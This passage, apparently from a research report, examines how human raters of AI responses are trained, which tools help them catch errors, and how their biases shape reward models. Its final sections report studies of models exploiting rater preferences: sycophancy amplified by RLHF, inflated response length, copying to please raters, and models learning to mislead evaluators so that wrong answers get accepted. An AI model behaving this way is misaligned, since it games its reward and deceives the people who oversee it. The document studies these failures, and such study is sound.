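Months of ordinary use may teach people more than any of these exercises. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five experienced users judged 60 articles, half of them machine-written, and were highly accurate without extra training, while people with less experience did little better than chance. The sample is small, and people who are already good at judging prose may also use ChatGPT more for writing. Again, the participants were judging whether a person or a machine wrote each article, not checking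 its facts.

### Learning how to look things up

The best evidence that short training can improve fact-checking comes from a web-search experiment. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) gave Mechanical Turk workers questions that usually took several searches to answer. They assigned the about 1,870 people who started the task to five groups in rotation. Four groups first trained on two questions, and then all five groups got five new ones.

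Untrained workers answered 48% of the new questions correctly. Workers who had read an expert's step-by-step solutions to the two training questions got 61% right. Those who had judged other workers' solutions got 55% right, and those who had only answered two extra questions got 54% right.

The weakest training was the kind vendors provide when they explain a missed gold item. Workers tried each of the two training questions, then saw the correct answer and the expert's solution. They got only 51% of the new questions right. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that these workers looked for what they had got wrong and ignored the rest of the solution. Many wrong answers came from stopping halfway, such as naming a book when the question asked for something about its author. After training, these workers were less likely than any other group to stop halfway, but they did worst on a question where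 that mistake couldn't arise.

Dropouts make some of these comparisons unreliable. Only about a quarter of the people who had to answer the training questions themselves finished a test question. The main comparison, between people who read expert solutions and people who had no training, is more reliable because nearly equal shares of the two groups (52% and 53%) finished at least one test question.

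Experts may not have to write all the examples. In a second experiment, workers who judged one short and one long solution by other workers did as well as those who read expert solutions. In the first experiment, workers had seemed to learn more from longer solutions, whether or not the answers were right, probably because those solutions showed more of the search. A vendor could therefore train raters with good raters' notes on how they checked a claim, ideally after correcting any wrong answers.

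These workers learned a method they could use on new topics, which is what a developer wants. But they started with only a question. A rater reading response A to the cycling question already has an answer that sounds right and must first decide that it needs checking, a decision Doroudi and colleagues didn't test.

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) also trained Mechanical Turk workers. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, a summary by the discussion leader Adam for a university class, describes their experiment. Workers counted people in pictures, judged the mood of tweets, found the odd word out and rated the credibility of news on Twitter. Training improved the quality of work on most of these tasks. Bonuses, which went to workers who matched the majority whether or not the majority was right, added the least. Workers had to get sample items right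 before they could begin, so the training was also a qualification test, and some of the improvement may have come from keeping weaker workers out.

Training people to mark errors in model responses would be even closer to the raters' job, but there is little published evidence of how much it helps. Badawi and colleagues' workshop, for example, had no comparison group.

### New subjects and a two-day delay

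*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer course of training, a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. At a French middle school, 76 students attended the workshop and 40 didn't. Those who attended criticized model answers as a class and revised prompts, on subjects unrelated to the later test. Two days after the workshop, both groups worked through six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

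Students who had attended the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to good and bad prompts when judging correctness. After using a bad prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for students who had not attended. This is encouraging because they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious, and had applied what they learned to new subjects.

There are several reasons for caution. Class timetables determined who attended, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. The researchers also excluded 27 students who had attended the workshop but missed the test. They didn't read the students' chats, so they used the quality of each prompt to estimate whether the answer was likely to be good. Most importantly, bad prompts tended to produce vague or incomplete answers, and vagueness is easier to notice than a false claim stated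 precisely and confidently.

Teaching people where a model tends to fail is another way to prepare them for new questions. In an experiment in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), participants learned a model's failure patterns and then predicted which questions it would get wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their predictions improved in ten subjects and got worse in four. One explanation is that people had trouble telling which questions fit the descriptions. For example, a rater who knows that a model mishandles averages may not realize that the cycling question involves one.

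### Checking or taste

There is good reason to think that training teaches people to check. Many of the errors that raters miss require no special knowledge to catch, like those in Zhou and colleagues' grade-school maths solutions. Raters who miss these errors mostly need a habit of checking, which they could plausibly acquire by watching an expert work through an example. In Doroudi and colleagues' study, workers adopted an expert's method after two examples and used it on new questions. In Milička and colleagues' study, feedback made participants rely less on which passage was easier to read. If raters learned to work out the answer to the cycling question before reading the responses, A's friendly tone would influence them much less.

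The same experiments support the view that training mostly teaches the developer's taste. Milička and colleagues' participants picked up a model's style from 17 pairs, without anyone describing it. Raters who get feedback from a developer's answer key will probably learn the developer's preferences about length and tone just as quickly. Raters can practise judging style on every item, because every response has a length and a tone, but a search that exposes one false claim may be useless for the next. Raters may also learn which answer to expect, as Le and colleagues' workers seem to have done. Either way, scores on ordinary gold items would go up, so the developer might believe it had taught raters to check claims.

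The effect of training probably depends on what raters practise. The evidence favours worked examples over general warnings. Clark and colleagues and Doroudi and colleagues both got their best results by showing people how an expert reached a judgement. Longer instructions gained two points, and the text about ChatGPT's limits mainly made students distrustful. None of these experiments tested whether training helps people catch more false claims in well-written responses, though it is reasonable to guess that it does.

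### An experiment that could settle it

A developer could test whether training helps raters catch errors by randomly assigning its next intake of raters to three groups. The first would only read the guidelines. The second would get the developer's usual training in applying them. The third would spend the same amount of time on responses with known errors, trying to find each error and then studying how an expert had found it. Comparing the two trained groups would show whether practice at finding errors helps raters catch more of them than the usual training does.

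All three groups would then judge single responses and mark any errors. Each test question would need four versions of the response, so that polish and correctness varied separately. For the cycling question, A is polished and wrong, B is plain and right, and F, the short response that also gives 22.5 km/h, is plain and wrong. The fourth version, polished and right, would have A's greeting and bold type but the correct calculation. Each rater would see only one of the four, and the developer would rotate the versions so that a quarter of each group saw each one.

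Researchers already use parts of this design to study other questions. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), an experiment on web search, 560 people saw a rotating mix of accurate, slightly false and badly false responses. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares ways of displaying a model's reasoning, and its participants also had to pick the step that contained the planted error.

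If the practice taught raters to check responses, they would find more errors in both polished and plain ones, and would flag correct responses about as often as before. If it taught them to distrust polish, they would flag more polished responses, including correct ones. If it made them more suspicious in general, they would flag more responses of all four kinds, whether polished or plain, correct or incorrect.

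The test would have to cover subjects that didn't appear in the training, so raters who had practised on average speeds and drug doses might get questions about tax and history. The developer would test everyone again about a month later with new items, since raters need to remember what they learned for longer than two days. The developer should also include some verified errors from its current model alongside the planted ones, because a model trained on people's judgements may make mistakes that mislead even experienced raters.

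The experiment would not have to be very large. To compare detection rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p*, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. For a rise from 60% to 70%, *n* is about 356.

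But judgements by the same rater aren't independent, because a careful person tends to be careful on every item. If each rater judges *m* flawed responses and the correlation between one rater's judgements is *r*, the developer has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With 20 flawed responses per rater and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9. The developer would then need 356 × 2.9 ÷ 20, or about 52 raters per group. Each rater would also judge around 20 sound responses, to measure false alarms.

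Fifty-two raters would be enough to detect a ten-point rise across all the flawed responses. Detecting it among the polished ones alone would take about 68 raters per group, because each rater would see only ten of those. If a quarter of the raters didn't return for the second test, the developer would have to start with 91 per group, or 273 in all. At three minutes a response and $20 an hour, the two tests would cost about $20,000 in wages, plus the cost of the training and of writing and verifying the items. Mercor alone pays its contractors many times that in a day, so cost is unlikely to be why nobody has published such an experiment.

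## Giving raters time, tools and narrower questions

A developer can also change the task rather than the raters. It can ask whether one sentence is true instead of which response is better, supply search results, or pay raters for ten minutes instead of three. These changes can help raters find errors they would otherwise miss, but each requires different training.

### Scores or choices

Developers often collect comparisons because they expect people to choose between two responses more reliably than they can grade one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 students in a graduate computer science course. After an hour of training, the students scored single responses from 1 to 5. At another time, they compared the same responses in pairs. The study used 720 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, and two students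 judged each pair.

The students agreed with each other about equally in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. But Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the response a student's scores favoured matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting a tie as a separate answer. In 12% of cases, the two favoured opposite responses. The pairs that students disagreed on most were also largely different in the two formats.

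Some of these reversals would probably have happened even if the students had used the same format twice, which the study didn't test. The study also left "quality" undefined and measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it gives developers no reason to expect that changing the format will help raters catch errors. For example, a rater who believes response A's claim that the two legs of the ride "count equally" will give A a high score and also choose it over B.

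Raters need slightly different training for each format. Those who score responses need examples of what each score means, and those who compare responses need a rule for pairs in which both are wrong.

### Marking the faulty words

Asking raters to highlight the faulty words seems more promising, because they have to find an error before they can mark it. But they may also highlight words that are fine.

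In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 crowd workers check short, model-written hotel advertisements against the longer descriptions they came from. Workers marked anything that contradicted the description, didn't appear in it, or took something out of context. Two workers judged each of 496 advertisements.

The researchers measured the overlap with F1, which is 1 if two sets of markings are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. F1 was 0.34 for hotels with longer descriptions and 0.28 for those with shorter ones. When markings also had to name the same type of error to count as a match, it fell to 0.20 and 0.11.

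Part of the disagreement may be about where an error begins and ends, but many markings were wrong. The company's own experts reviewed 60 of them and, in 32 cases, found no error in the marked text. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description marked it as unsupported.

The researchers had tried to prevent this with instructions. They ran three pilots, partly to check that the guidelines were clear, told workers to use the browser's search function, and paid a bonus for passing two attention checks. Only 24% passed. This suggests that clear instructions do little for workers who aren't reading closely, and that a more demanding form doesn't make them read. The result is weaker evidence against span marking by trained raters, because Schmidtová and colleagues don't report any practice with feedback or a qualification test.

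This practice should include sound responses as well as faulty ones, and teach raters to distinguish "this is false" from "I couldn't find this". A separate button for the second answer would let the developer send those claims to someone else instead of recording them as errors.

### Checking one claim at a time

A developer can narrow the question further by splitting a response into claims and asking the rater to judge each one. In response A, the rater would have to decide whether the two legs count equally, instead of reading past that claim on the way to the answer. But the next claim, that (15 + 30) ÷ 2 is 22.5, is correct on its own, so raters also have to learn to check whether each step follows from the one before.

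A list of claims also can't include what the response left out. Omissions were already the hardest errors for Park and colleagues' participants, so raters need a final question about what is missing.

The larger problem is that small false alarm rates add up. Suppose a correct response has 20 sentences and a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Requiring two raters to flag the same sentence cuts this to about 5%. But if each rater catches 80% of false sentences, both will flag only 64% of them.

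Real raters make far more mistakes than that. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people recruited through Prolific checked single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. They could search the web, and their verdicts matched those of more reliable raters 75.1% of the time. The researchers used single sentences because the right answer was easier to establish for a sentence than for a whole response, and a developer writing gold items has the same reason to use them. The study didn't compare this method with rating whole responses, so it can't show whether the narrower question helped.

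### Search results without a verdict

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to know how AI could help these raters. They built a checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. On its own, it judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted raters.

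The researchers then showed different parts of the checker's output to separate groups, averaging about 72 raters each. The table compares each group's results on these 280 difficult sentences with those of raters who had no help.

| What raters saw | When the checker's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
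| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with quotations clearly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw them still had to reach their own conclusions, and the quotations could help even when the checker had misread them.

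The full reasoning and verdict helped more when the checker was right, raising accuracy from 71% to 86%. But the checker was wrong about four in ten of these sentences, so a drop of about 23 points on the ones it got wrong would cancel the gain. If it were right 90% of the time, the same gain and drop would raise overall accuracy by about 11 points. A developer who tested the tool on easy sentences would therefore see an improvement even though raters were still accepting its mistakes.

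Accuracy was highest when the checker and the raters divided the work. When the checker labelled the sentences on which its confidence was high and a majority of unassisted raters decided the rest, accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the raters saw quotations, but some of these raters had practised in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they tested on, so accuracy might be slightly lower on new ones.

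Help that suits beginners may not suit experienced raters. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Developers therefore have to keep testing a tool as the raters using it improve.

### What the Skywork percentages measure

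People without AI tools can look much worse than people and models together, but the comparison depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, to label preference comparisons for a family of reward models. The annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a model run any code. They could also consult chatbots, but couldn't let them make the decision.

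The researchers later had some of these pairs labelled again in four ways and compared the results with the original labels.

| Who labelled the pairs again | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human guidance and similar labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The first column covers pairs with an uncontroversial answer, and the second covers pairs on which reasonable people might disagree. For the last row, a search program found similar pairs that people had already labelled and added them to the models' instructions as examples.

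All eight figures measure agreement with the team's earlier labels, so 81% doesn't mean that people without tools were wrong about 19% of objective pairs. Some of those labels may be wrong, and the people who made them could consult chatbots, which favours methods that use models. The examples in the last row came from the same collection of human labels, so the models may have partly learned the team's standard. Learning that standard is useful for questions of taste but doesn't show that the models got more facts right.

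In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. Before any labelling, the sets had produced scores within 0.6 points of one another.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
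| Notes on the task and what to look for as well | 72.1 |
| Notes, search engines, chatbots and rules for using them | 74.2 |

The gain of 0.4 from ordinary labelling could easily be chance, but the gain of 3.2 from the full procedure is much too large for that. The test doesn't show whether search, code or chatbots mattered most. Unlimited time doesn't explain the gain either, since annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each of the project's pairs.

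To save time, the team had models mark many objective responses as correct or incorrect before an annotator read them. This seems risky, because Jain and colleagues' results suggest that people can accept such verdicts too readily, especially verdicts that come with reasoning or a confidence score.

### Errors found and errors invented

Developers can also ask a model to list possible errors and let the rater decide which are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tested an early version of this method on computer code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code, as did CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write criticisms.

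The contractors who reviewed the code reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language, took a median of about 50 minutes per example, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs than they did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

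CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust how many points it raised by having it write several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model score + *w* × number of passages criticized

where *w* sets how much to favour longer critiques. Longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

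Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often kept or deleted its comments but added their own less often. That worked well for code, where the model found more bugs than people did, but it is a bad habit on tasks where people notice problems that models miss.

*JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and language errors in model responses, gives an example of such a task. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character goes to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Two native speakers and two models independently marked errors in each of 1,050 responses. The speakers then checked each other's markings and the models'. An error stayed in the dataset only if every person who checked it agreed.

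Across countries and languages, people accepted 84–93% of the errors models had found, but 64–87% of those another person had found. The models concentrated more on grammar and checkable facts, which are easier to confirm. People may also have deferred to the models' explanations, though the study didn't test this. A developer could test it by mixing some false but well-explained suggestions with the real ones.

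The best model tested on the finished dataset found only 48% of the errors that people had found. A rater who only confirmed or rejected that model's suggestions would miss the rest. *JuICE* avoided this by having people mark errors before they saw the models' markings, which is a good rule for raters too.

### Teaching raters to reject a false suggestion

Raters who use these tools need practice at rejecting plausible but wrong suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in a related task in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check whether each figure that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures and made some wrong.

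Participants caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the tutorial's rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Being more suspicious in general can't solve this problem, because people need to know the subject to tell which suggestions to reject.

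People with a lower opinion of AI caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which gave an advantage to people inclined to reject them.

The form also affected participants' decisions. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy changed little. A developer who asks for an explanation only when raters reject a suggestion will probably get the same result. Asking for evidence either way would mean that accepting no longer takes less work. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect.

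Suppose a tool flags response B, the correct answer to the cycling question, with the comment: "Serious error. The average of 15 and 30 is 22.5, so 20 km/h is too low." The sum is right, which makes the comment persuasive. A trainer could teach raters to handle it in three steps:

1. Record a verdict before opening the tool's comments. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and others in which this kind of step reduced overreliance on AI.
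2. Find the evidence for the comment by redoing the calculation or opening the source. Here, 60 km in three hours is 20 km/h.
3. Accept or reject the comment on that evidence alone and write it down. If there is no way to check, record that instead of trusting the tool's confidence.

The practice set also needs true suggestions, such as a comment that identifies the error in A. The trainer should score the two kinds separately, as in a qualification test.

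### More time

Raters need time to carry out these steps, but none of these studies tested how time limits affect the number of errors people catch. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others in which people relied more on an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. Tight time limits may therefore reduce accuracy more when raters also see a tool's verdict.

In Beck and colleagues' data, time and accuracy had almost no direct correlation. After the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, slower people caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also raised more false alarms. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful people.

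Jain and colleagues' raters also slowed down as they became more accurate. In the first round, unassisted raters completed about 25 ratings an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. In the final round, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time, and the average pace across all groups was 13 ratings an hour. A majority vote in the first round combined about five or six ratings of each sentence, which took roughly 13 minutes of rating time, and was right 80.6% of the time. One rating at the later pace took under five minutes and was slightly more accurate. If a developer can get similar results, paying one practised rater to work slowly would be cheaper than paying several to rush. But the extra time may not have caused the improvement, because the later raters had more practice and the less capable ones may have stopped taking part.

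Giving raters more time also has limits. OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and still missed many bugs, partly because they didn't know the software well enough. Raters need to learn to use the extra time by working out the answer first, then checking the claims that would do the most harm if false, and passing the task on if they don't know how to check them.

A developer could test whether extra time helps by randomly assigning raters 3, 6 or 12 minutes to judge the same responses, some with known errors. It would have to pay by the hour and count false alarms as well as errors caught. If raters caught more errors with 6 minutes than with 3, but no more with 12, they would probably have run out of checks they knew how to do. The developer should then spend money on training or a specialist instead of more rating time.

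## How raters' habits reach the trained model

Some of the mistakes raters make cancel out when a developer trains a reward model on their judgements, while others grow during reinforcement learning.

### Random mistakes and shared habits

Reward models usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

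Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters choose A in a fraction *p* of comparisons, A's best-fitting lead is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

Suppose raters choose A, the polished wrong answer to the cycling question, 60% of the time. The gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. With 100 judgements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, so the developer can barely tell that raters prefer A. With 10,000, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45. The extra labels make the estimate more precise, but the reward model still learns to score the wrong answer higher.

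Random mistakes do less damage than consistent ones. Suppose half of a team checks the sum and chooses correctly 80% of the time. What the reward model learns then depends on how the other half chooses.

| What the other half does | Share of choices for B, the correct answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the sum too | 80% | 1.39 in favour of B |
| Clicks at random | 65% | 0.62 in favour of B |
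| Always picks the more polished response | 40% | 0.41 in favour of A |

Raters who click at random shrink the gap between the two answers but leave the correct one ahead, and the developer can buy more judgements to measure the smaller gap precisely. Raters who judge by polish put the wrong answer ahead, and majority voting then increases its lead. If three people from the last team judge each pair, A wins the majority vote 65% of the time, compared with 60% when one person judges.

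Raters can develop a shared bias without influencing one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. Neither averaging nor checks based on agreement would remove such a shift. The paper proposes ways to test this but reports no experiment. Tight time limits could plausibly have a similar effect, because everyone on a project would skip the same slow checks.

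Reward models seem to tolerate a fair amount of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes training one on HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, with different amounts of random label noise. On two benchmarks, the model scored close to one trained without added noise when 25% of the labels were corrupted, and about at chance when all of them were. Noise did more harm on reasoning and difficult chat questions, where raters are more likely to miss an error, than on safety questions.

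Real mistakes are also spread unevenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, are noisy, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A label flagged as noisy isn't necessarily wrong, since many of these preferences are subjective. Still, raters could have a low average error rate and judge the hardest prompts very poorly.

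### How much a majority vote helped OpenAI

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of Reddit post summaries, found that one labeler's choice between two summaries matched a researcher's 72% of the time. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised this to 77%.

If the researchers were always right and the labelers made independent mistakes, the majority of three labelers should have matched the researchers 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81% of the time. The actual rate was lower, possibly because the labelers shared some bad habits.

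But the researchers weren't always right. On another set of comparisons, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If the researchers' mistakes were also independent, each researcher would pick the better summary about 84% of the time and each labeler about 82%. A majority of three labelers would then be right about 92% of the time but match a researcher only about 78% of the time, because when they disagreed, the researcher would often be wrong. That is close to the observed 77%.

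Noise in the researchers' labels therefore explains most of the shortfall. Differences in difficulty between pairs could explain the rest, since voting helps little when each labeler is close to guessing. The result is weak evidence that labelers share habits. It also can't rule out habits that labelers shared with the researchers, who had trained the labelers to agree with them.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out labelers with poor agreement, but it didn't improve the reward model. Dropping judgements that labelers had made with low confidence made it worse. The paper doesn't explain why, but there are several likely reasons:

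- OpenAI had already dismissed the weakest labelers, so those who remained may not have differed much.
- Removing people also removes data. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and even a labeler who is right 65% of the time adds some information.
- Noisy researcher labels make it harder to identify the weak labelers in the first place.
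- The researchers measured the reward model's accuracy against judgements from the same workforce. Removing a habit common to that workforce might not have counted as an improvement.

This is one old project on short summaries, but it suggests that removing raters for low agreement alone is unlikely to help much. It doesn't show whether removing raters who consistently judge by how polished the writing is would help.

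The reward model had learned a good deal about content. The larger version preferred an accurate summary to one that swapped the roles of the people described 97.2% of the time. But it also exaggerated the labelers' preference for longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

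### From a small preference to a large one

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a strong habit in the language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for models that agree with users' mistaken beliefs. Under ideal training, the probability of each response is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

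where β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model starts by writing responses like A and B equally often, and A's score is 0.41 higher. With β at 1, it writes A 60% of the time. With β at 5, that rises to 88%, and with β at 10, to 98%. Raters who favoured A in three comparisons out of five have produced a model that almost never writes B.

The same formula shows how raters can find a model harder to judge after training. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, with errors of ten equally common kinds. In nine kinds, polish hides the error, and raters prefer the wrong answer to a correct one 60% of the time. In the tenth, the error is obvious, and raters choose the correct answer 99% of the time. Training with β at 1 almost eliminates the obvious errors, but the share of wrong answers rises from 50% to 57%. When raters compare a wrong answer with a correct one, they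 pick the correct one 46% of the time before training and 40% afterwards. They are as careful as before, but the model now makes few of the errors they can easily spot.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in publicly available reward models. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that accepted the mistake got a higher average score.

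They then had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the second half of the argument, that optimization strengthens whatever the reward model favours. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the researchers didn't trace the scores back to particular human judgements.

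They also conjecture that the problem is worst when raters judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves, since they may share the mistake in the prompt. If so, a developer could reduce sycophancy at almost no cost by having someone else rate the responses.

### Why NVIDIA's model wrote so much more

Length is a clearer example because both the raters' preference and its effect are easy to measure. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the three English-language pools of NVIDIA's dataset and another on the multilingual pool. They then used each reward model to train Llama 3.3 70B and measured the resulting models' responses on three sets of test prompts.

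| Reward model | How much longer preferred responses were in its data | Change in the language model's response length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9–19% | +238% to +279% |
| Multilingual | 4% | −5% to 0% |

On one set, the average response grew from about 1,800 characters to 6,900. When a user asked for a folk melody in a standard text notation, the original model gave a tune and a short explanation. After training with the English reward model, it also explained the basics of the notation, described how to play the tune, and gave tips for composing another.

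Wang and colleagues suspect that the English reward model learned the raters' preference for longer responses. During reinforcement learning, the language model then exploited that preference by writing responses much longer than those the reward model was trained on. Wang and colleagues add that the extra material may help beginners, and that many of the general raters, whom NVIDIA hadn't selected for expertise, may have been beginners on niche topics.

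Length may be justified in some responses, but the reward model's preference for it also affected its judgement of correctness. The researchers tested both reward models on pairs in which one response was correct and the other contained a planted error. When both responses were short, the English reward model chose the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect response was longer, and to 54.9% when it also had headings, bold type and lists. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3% and then 76.7%.

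These are reversed items for a reward model, and they are much cheaper to run than a test of human raters. A developer can use them before reinforcement learning begins, when there is still time to collect better judgements.

The comparison between the two reward models is confounded because their data came from different vendors, languages and kinds of prompt, and NVIDIA trained the language model for more steps with the English reward model. The study also didn't measure whether the longer responses contained more errors. The responses' score from GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.29 to 9.24 on one benchmark, but an automated judge may also score longer responses higher.

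### When the same raters evaluate the model

Evaluators who share the original raters' habits won't notice those habits in the finished model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues encountered this problem in OpenAI's first project on summaries, which used raters from Scale AI, and described it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

Raters chose the trained model's summaries over ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters liked summaries that just copied the first three sentences slightly better than the model's.

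One advantage of copying is that a sentence taken from an article is usually true to it. The researchers found 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, far more than for models that paraphrased. They had also told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. But this doesn't explain why raters liked the copies so much more than summaries by human writers. The researchers suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy.

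Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the group of raters who trained it. A good result shows that the model satisfies those raters, but not that they are judging what the developer cares about. In their project, the raters' verdict alone would have suggested that the model wrote much better than people.

Stiennon and colleagues designed their project partly in response to this failure. They collected judgements in large batches instead of continuously, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and gave them regular feedback. This brought labelers closer to the researchers' idea of a good summary, which may be the best standard available, but for factual questions a developer needs evaluators who can find errors that the original raters missed.

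### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model's RLHF training. The models were small and are now old, but the evaluators were better prepared than those in most studies of untrained raters.

In the first task, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers to a question, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students with experience of this kind of reading. These evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

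The second task used Deepseek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. They earned up to $9 for a confident correct verdict and as little as $1 for a confident wrong one. Both groups did warm-up examples first, and the researchers used error rates to check their skill.

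The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, with different reward models. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from public votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

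| Setup | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their answers in all three setups, although the models were hardly more accurate. (A "missed error" here is an accepted wrong answer, which the paper calls a "false positive.") In the first setup, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%, and their verdicts overall became less accurate than random guessing.

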